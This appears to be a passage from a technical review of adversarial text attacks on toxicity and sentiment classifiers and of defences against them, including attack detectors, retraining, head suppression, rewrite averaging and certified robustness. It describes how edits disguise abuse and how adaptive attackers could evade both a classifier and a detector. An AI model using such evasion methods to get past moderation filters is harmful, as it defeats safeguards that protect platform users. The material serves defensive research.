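Asthana and colleagues set a detection task, in which a program classifies a text as clean or attacked, and a labelling task, in which it also identifies the attack. The labelling task has twelve classes, one for clean text and eleven for attacks, with the two versions of TextBugger counted as one attack.

Their baseline fine-tunes a BERT model on the task, then joins BERT's vector for the text to three groups of measurements:

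- Surface features of the text include its length, unusual characters, repeated spaces and words that mix upper and lower case. DeepWordBug's "dissatAsfied" stands out on the last of these.
- Language models measure how surprising the text is. RoBERTa supplies the probability of each token in its context, and GPT-2 supplies the perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text.
- The victim model supplies its confidence scores, the activity and gradients in each of its layers, and the influence of each token on its prediction.

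A final classifier uses all of these numbers to make the decision. The best version uses gradient-boosted trees, which are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Computing the third group of numbers requires access to the victim model's internals, which a platform has for its own classifier.

The table averages the published results over the three victim models. The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class.

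| Dataset | Detection, BERT alone | Detection, all features | Labelling, BERT alone | Labelling, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Change | 89.0% | 90.0% | 70.3% | 76.0% |
| IMDB | 92.0% | 94.6% | 68.0% | 78.7% |
| SST-2 | 93.0% | 92.4% | 58.5% | 65.0% |
| Wikipedia | 87.9% | 91.6% | 45.7% | 53.7% |
| Hatebase | 90.2% | 92.1% | 56.1% | 63.3% |
| Civil Comments | 87.1% | 89.7% | 59.7% | 63.5% |
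| Average | 89.9% | 91.7% | 59.7% | 66.7% |

Guessing would score 50% on detection and 8.3% on labelling. The extra measurements add only about two points to detection, so most of the evidence of an attack is in the text itself. They add seven points to labelling. Labelling is harder because several attacks make similar edits. For example, TextFooler and FasterGenetic both replace words with others that have similar word vectors.

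### What 92% accuracy means on a real platform

The tests give clean and attacked texts equal weight, but on a real platform attacks are probably rare. Suppose attackers have edited 100 of 10,000 posts, and the detector correctly classifies 92% of both the edited and the clean posts.

Genuine alarms = 92% of 100 = 92

False alarms = 8% of 9,900 = 792

Of the 884 alarms, 792 are false, or about nine in ten. For at least half of the alarms to be real attacks, the detector would have to flag no more than 0.9% of clean posts while still catching 92 attacks.

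The 92% may also be too high for the toxicity datasets because of how TCAB samples its clean texts. Every attack on these datasets turns a "toxic" prediction into "non-toxic", whereas the clean texts are a random sample from the test set. About 83% of Hatebase tweets are toxic. If the clean sample has the same balance, a rule that flags every tweet the victim model classifies as non-toxic would catch all the attacks and wrongly flag roughly 17% of the clean tweets. Its balanced accuracy would be about 92%, the same as the trained detector's. On a real platform, where most posts are harmless, the rule would flag almost every post.

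Detectors can use a different shortcut on Wikipedia and Civil Comments. More than 90% of the clean comments are harmless, while most attacked comments are still abusive, so a detector can gain accuracy by recognizing abuse. A fairer test would compare attacked comments only with clean comments that the victim model also classifies as non-toxic. The sentiment datasets have neither shortcut, because they include attacks from positive to negative and from negative to positive. Detection works about as well on them, so the detectors must also have learned some real signs of editing.

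### What the edits reveal about the attacker

In their 2021 paper, Xie and colleagues tried to infer facts about the attacker without naming the attack. They trained simple classifiers to answer three yes-or-no questions about each attacked text, and the average accuracies were as follows:

- whether the attacker had access to the victim's internals: 74%
- whether the attack edited whole words or characters: 75%
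- whether it used rules to keep the text coherent: 78%

The first figure is the least useful, because the team's access labels don't consistently match the information that the attacks use.

They also tried to locate the edits. When an attack had changed "Vile and tacky" to "Hateful and dorky", a BERT-based locator flagged all three words, including the unchanged "and". It also missed some lookalike letters because BERT's tokenizer strips accents from the input, which turns "îs" back into "is". Its F1 score, which balances missed edits against false alarms, was 0.74, compared with 0.53 for guessing.

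The yes-or-no classifiers worked best when they used the victim's activations instead of BERT's vector for the text. That advantage disappeared when Xie and colleagues trained them on attacks from one dataset and tested them on attacks from another. Classifiers using activations then scored 50% to 55%, close to guessing, while those using BERT's vectors scored 54% to 63%. A detector that relies on a victim's internals may therefore need retraining whenever the platform changes its classifier or the kind of text it handles.

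### Attacks the detector has not seen

TCAB's labelling task assumes a known, finite list of attacks, so a classifier trained for it has to label a new attack as one of the known ones or as clean text. The yes-or-no detector doesn't have to name the attack, but it learns from the same examples, most of which contain misspellings, odd characters or words that don't fit. A fluent paraphrase from a language model may contain none of these. Its words will probably be more predictable than a typical person's, while the detector has learned to look for less predictable ones.

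TCAB's test set can't show how serious this problem is, because it contains the same attacks as the training set, applied to different original texts. A simple test would be to train the detector on all but one of the attacks and see whether it detects the missing one, but Asthana and colleagues don't report doing this. The dataset experiment by Xie and colleagues doesn't show how serious the problem is either, because it also used the same attacks in training and testing.

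The closest evidence comes from toxicity classifiers. In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) disguised Jigsaw comments in nine ways. Five were familiar character edits, and another replaced letters with asterisks. The other three replaced phrases with abbreviations, surrounded the comment with authoritative-sounding text, or added distracting words. They fine-tuned a BERT classifier on one disguise at a time and tested it on all nine. Each classifier did well on the disguise it had trained on but worse on nearly all the others, often no better than guessing.

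This shows that learning one kind of edit may not help much with another, even when both are simple changes to letters. It doesn't prove that TCAB's detector would fail in the same way, because detecting edits is a different task from detecting toxicity.

### Training on TaeBench

Zhu and colleagues used TaeBench, their filtered collection of attacks on toxicity classifiers, to train two classifiers. The table shows the results for DistilBERT. The first column of figures gives the F1 score on ordinary comments, and the others cover attacks from the collection that they kept out of training.

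| Training data | F1, ordinary comments | Attacked toxic comments missed | Attacked harmless comments flagged | Balanced accuracy on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comments only | 81.4% | 75.0% | 56.4% | 34.3% |
| Plus unfiltered toxic attacks | 79.2% | 16.6% | 76.3% | 53.6% |
| Plus filtered toxic attacks | 80.4% | 14.6% | 75.1% | 55.2% |
| Plus filtered toxic and harmless attacks | 81.9% | 12.7% | 65.5% | 60.9% |
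| The same, with harmless attacks repeated to balance the two | 82.0% | 16.3% | 53.0% | 65.4% |

Adding filtered toxic attacks to the training data cut the misses from 75.0% to 14.6%, but the classifier also flagged three quarters of the attacked harmless comments, up from 56.4%. It scored 55.2% in the last column, where a classifier that flagged every text would score 50%. All the attacked comments added were toxic, so it probably learned in part that odd-looking text is toxic. Adding harmless comments with the same kinds of edits counteracts this, and repeating them until the two groups were equal in size reduced the false alarms to 53.0%.

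Filtering the attacks before training made little difference. The first classifier's miss rate was 16.6% after training on unfiltered examples and 14.6% after training on the same number of filtered ones. For the second classifier, detoxify, unfiltered examples were very slightly better (22.9% versus 23.3%). The effect was probably small because most of the unfiltered attacks were still toxic and the filter removed only some of the wrong labels.

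Detoxify appears to have done much better overall. With balanced attacks, its misses fell from 54.3% to 22.9%, while its false alarms rose only from 1.6% to 4.0%. However, the false-alarm rates may come from a different, much smaller test set. TaeBench has 1,575 attacked harmless comments from Jigsaw and 126 from Twitter. All five published false-alarm rates for detoxify correspond to whole numbers of texts out of 126, and two can't come from 1,575. In an earlier test by the same team, the original detoxify flagged 2.4% of the attacked harmless tweets but most of the attacked harmless Jigsaw comments, so the low rates are weak evidence of how it performs on Jigsaw comments.

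### Giving the attacker another try

Zhu and colleagues describe their test attacks as unseen. The individual texts were new to the trained classifier, but they came from the same 25 recipes, which had searched for weak points in older proxy models and not in the trained classifier itself.

An adaptive test lets the attacker target the retrained classifier directly. For DistilBERT, this would mean rerunning TextFooler and the other recipes against the retrained classifier and comparing success rates at the same query budget. The result could be very different, since Charmer's edits in DecisionRobust worked far better on the model it attacked than on the others. A retrained classifier tested only on previously collected attacks is like those other models, because the attacks weren't made against it.

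The same test applies to attack detectors. An attacker could change the goal function so that an edit succeeds only if the toxicity classifier labels the text "non-toxic" and the detector labels it "clean". TCAB's attacks did not have to get past a detector, so the 91.7% applies to attackers who don't know about the detector.

### Keeping up with new disguises

Platforms can also retrain their classifiers whenever users invent a new disguise. ContiGuard, proposed by Kang and colleagues, learns the nine disguises one after another. This is difficult because a network trained on a new disguise tends to forget the earlier ones.

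ContiGuard addresses this in three ways. A language model writes notes on what a disguised comment probably means and why it might be toxic, and the classifier reads the notes alongside the comment. Training also strengthens the features that best separate toxic from harmless text. Finally, the system keeps a few examples of each old disguise and penalizes changes in how the network represents them.

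After the ninth disguise, average accuracy was as follows:

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One disguise after another, with no protection against forgetting | 78.3% |
| All the disguises together | 85.9% |
| ContiGuard | 86.5% |
| ContiGuard without the language model's notes | 82.0% |
| ContiGuard without stored examples | 84.7% |

ContiGuard beats training on everything together by only 0.6 points, and that lead depends on the notes. Without them, it falls four points behind. The classifier in the second row has no notes, so the comparison doesn't show that learning the disguises in sequence is better than keeping all the old data and retraining from scratch. A platform that can store its old examples may do about as well with the simpler method.

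The gain over unprotected training is more convincing, but it applies to disguises for which the platform already has labelled examples. ContiGuard's training set had 2,584 examples of each disguise. Users who invent a new one have an advantage until the platform has collected enough examples of it. The disguises also followed fixed rules, so the test did not include edits chosen specifically to fool ContiGuard. As a partial check, Kang and colleagues tested it on NoisyHate, a set of disguised comments written by real users. ContiGuard did better there than on its own test set, probably because the real users' disguises were milder.

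### Switching off attention heads

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) looked for the parts of a classifier that attacks exploit. They attacked BERT and RoBERTa classifiers with a gradient-based version of BERT-Attack and saved the successful edits. Each model contains 144 attention heads, small units that combine information from different words. The researchers set each head's output to zero in turn and measured the effect on the saved attacks.

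For RoBERTa trained on Jigsaw, switching off a single head raised accuracy on the attacks by 70.4 points, from almost zero to 70.6%. For BERT, switching off the best head raised it by 50.5 points. Switching off the same heads gave results within one point on attacks that the researchers had not used to find them.

They also compared head suppression with two forms of retraining. One shifts the word vectors slightly during training in the direction that most increases the model's loss, and the other adds stored attacks to the training data. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on Jigsaw and on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups.

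| Defence | Jigsaw, clean | Jigsaw, attacked | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 0.0% | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| Two heads switched off | 93.9% | 73.1% | 85.5% | 29.8% |
| Training on shifted vectors | 94.9% | 69.0% | 86.9% | 38.7% |
| Training on stored attacks | 83.6% | 59.1% | 86.5% | 58.9% |

Head suppression looks best on Jigsaw, where it recovers most of the accuracy lost to attacks and lowers accuracy on unattacked comments by only 0.6 points. But only 7.9% of those comments are toxic. On a set that is half toxic, switching off RoBERTa's most important head lowered accuracy by 11.6 points. On a set that is 90% toxic, switching off two heads lowered it by 36.9 points, which means the classifier stopped recognizing roughly 40 of every 100 toxic comments. Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that these heads mostly detect toxicity.

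This also makes the 70.4 points weak evidence of a defence against people who disguise abuse. The attack started from 7,400 Jigsaw comments, 583 of them toxic, and succeeded on 2,415, so at least 1,832 of the successes (76%) were harmless comments edited to look toxic. A classifier with a weakened toxicity detector correctly calls more of these harmless. A program that called every comment non-toxic would score at least 76% on the stored attacks, more than RoBERTa's 70.6%. On ToxiGen, where about half of the statements are toxic, head suppression recovered the least of the three methods.

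Recovery also differed between demographic groups. For BERT on the Jigsaw comments, it was 49.7 points for comments mentioning Black people, 57.5 for those mentioning white people, and 90.0 for those mentioning Hindus. The Hindu group had fewer than 30 attacked comments, as did several others with extreme results. On ToxiGen, recovery ranged from 9.8 points for statements about Chinese people to 43.2 for those about Native Americans.

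Furniturewala and Zubiaga interpret these gaps as unequal vulnerability, but the gaps reflect how much the repair helped each group, since the attacks had already reduced accuracy to nearly zero for the groups as a whole. Class balance could also explain part of the gap. If more of a group's comments are toxic, switching off a toxicity detector will restore fewer correct labels.

This study measured accuracy by scoring the stored attacks again. An attacker with the same access could compute gradients through the altered classifier and look for edits that exploit the remaining 142 or 143 heads. The figures therefore don't show how well the defence would hold against a new attack.

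### Averaging over rewrites

A different defence tries to undo an attack without knowing its type. In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a language model to rewrite each incoming post several times while keeping its meaning. The classifier scores the post and its rewrites, and the system averages the scores. Suppose a disguised insult scores 0.30 for toxicity, while its four rewrites score 0.80, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.60. The average is 0.65, so the system flags the post.

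The argument assumes that an attacked text still means what the original meant, and that the classifier is usually right about ordinary wordings of that meaning. If both hold, the attack has found a wording that the classifier happens to get wrong, and the rewrites return the text to wordings it usually gets right. Chai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the chance of a correct answer, which rises with the number of rewrites.

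The full system also combines several classifiers and learns how much weight to give each one's prediction. Training alternates between the classifiers and these weights, using newly generated attacks. The system improved accuracy under attack in tests on hate speech, rumours and extremist content.

The second assumption is the weaker one. If someone writes "I would love to send you to heaven today", a faithful rewrite may be just as indirect, so the classifier can miss every version. Averaging helps when errors depend on particular words, but much less when the classifier doesn't recognize the threat at all. An adaptive attacker would have to query the whole system, including the rewriting step, and look for texts whose rewrites also get past the classifier. That is harder than fooling one classifier, but the defense requires the platform to call a language model for each post.

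### Proving that no listed substitution works

An attack that fails doesn't prove that a classifier is robust, since a longer search might succeed. Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof. The researcher first lists the permitted substitutes for each word, then tries to prove that the label stays the same for every combination of them:

f(x′) = f(x) = y for every x′ that the list allows

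There are too many combinations to test individually, so the proof has to establish a limit on how far the classifier's scores can move. Suppose the raw score for "negative" is 2.0 higher than the score for "positive", and a proof shows that no listed rewording can change either score by more than 0.8. The gap can then shrink by at most 1.6, so the label can't change. If the limit were 1.2, the gap could shrink by up to 2.4 and the label might change, so robustness would not be proven. The classifier could still be robust, because its scores may never move that far.

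Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, calculate such limits with a growth bound matrix, M. Each entry Mᵢⱼ is at least as large as the steepest slope of output i with respect to input number j, over all permitted inputs. If an attack changes input number j by δⱼ, then

|Fᵢ(x′) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|

Adding the entries of M to the loss during training makes the network less sensitive to changes in its input. The table shows the accuracy of a BiLSTM on IMDB reviews. Interval bound propagation, an older certified method, passes a range of possible values through every layer of the network.

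| Training | Clean | PWWS | Genetic | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.1% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Interval bound propagation | 77.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Growth bound matrix | 89.6% | 76.8% | 77.8% | 84.3% |

The attacks apparently searched for edits against each defended classifier, so this is a stronger test than scoring stored examples. Growth bounds preserved accuracy on clean reviews, while the older method lost more than eleven points. Each round of training took 25 seconds with growth bounds and almost five minutes with the older method.

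The table doesn't report certified accuracy, the share of texts that a classifier gets right and for which a proof succeeds. Bouri and Saoud write that their method reaches 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, 16.7 points more than interval bound propagation, but these are the PSO results in the table. An attack that stays within the list can't push accuracy below the certified figure, yet accuracy under PWWS was 76.8%. If PWWS used the same list, no proof can cover 84.3% of the reviews. For an LSTM, which reads one word at a time, the published formula also bounds only one step. A proof for a whole review would have to carry the bound through every step and the final layer.

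Even a valid proof of robustness covers only the word substitutions on its list. Bouri and Saoud allow up to eight substitutes per word, chosen from words with nearby vectors. An attacker can still use typos, lookalike letters, added or deleted words, paraphrases and unlisted synonyms, which all fall outside the guarantee. The list can also include words that change the meaning. If "bad" is a listed substitute for "good", the proof holds only if a sentiment classifier gives both versions of a review the same label.

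A follow-up by Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also limits how quickly the slopes themselves change. It adds a second term to the limit, in which T bounds the second derivatives:

|Fᵢ(x′) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|

As written, this can't give tighter guarantees, although Bouri and colleagues say it does. M already covers the steepest slope anywhere, so the first term is a valid limit on its own, and the second term can only make it looser. Training with both terms might still help by producing a smoother network with smaller entries in M.

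The main result is 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions sorted by topic, which is 23.4 points higher than the earlier method. That puts the earlier method at 67.3%, which matches the accuracy of its convolutional network under the PSO attack, so the 90.7% is probably accuracy under attack too. But the earlier network classified only 72.8% of the clean questions correctly, and a classifier cannot be more accurate under attack than on the same texts before it. Either the new network is far better on clean questions, or the 90.7% counts only the questions it classified correctly before the attack. In the second case, if its clean accuracy is still around 73%, its accuracy under attack would be about 66%, slightly lower than the earlier method's.
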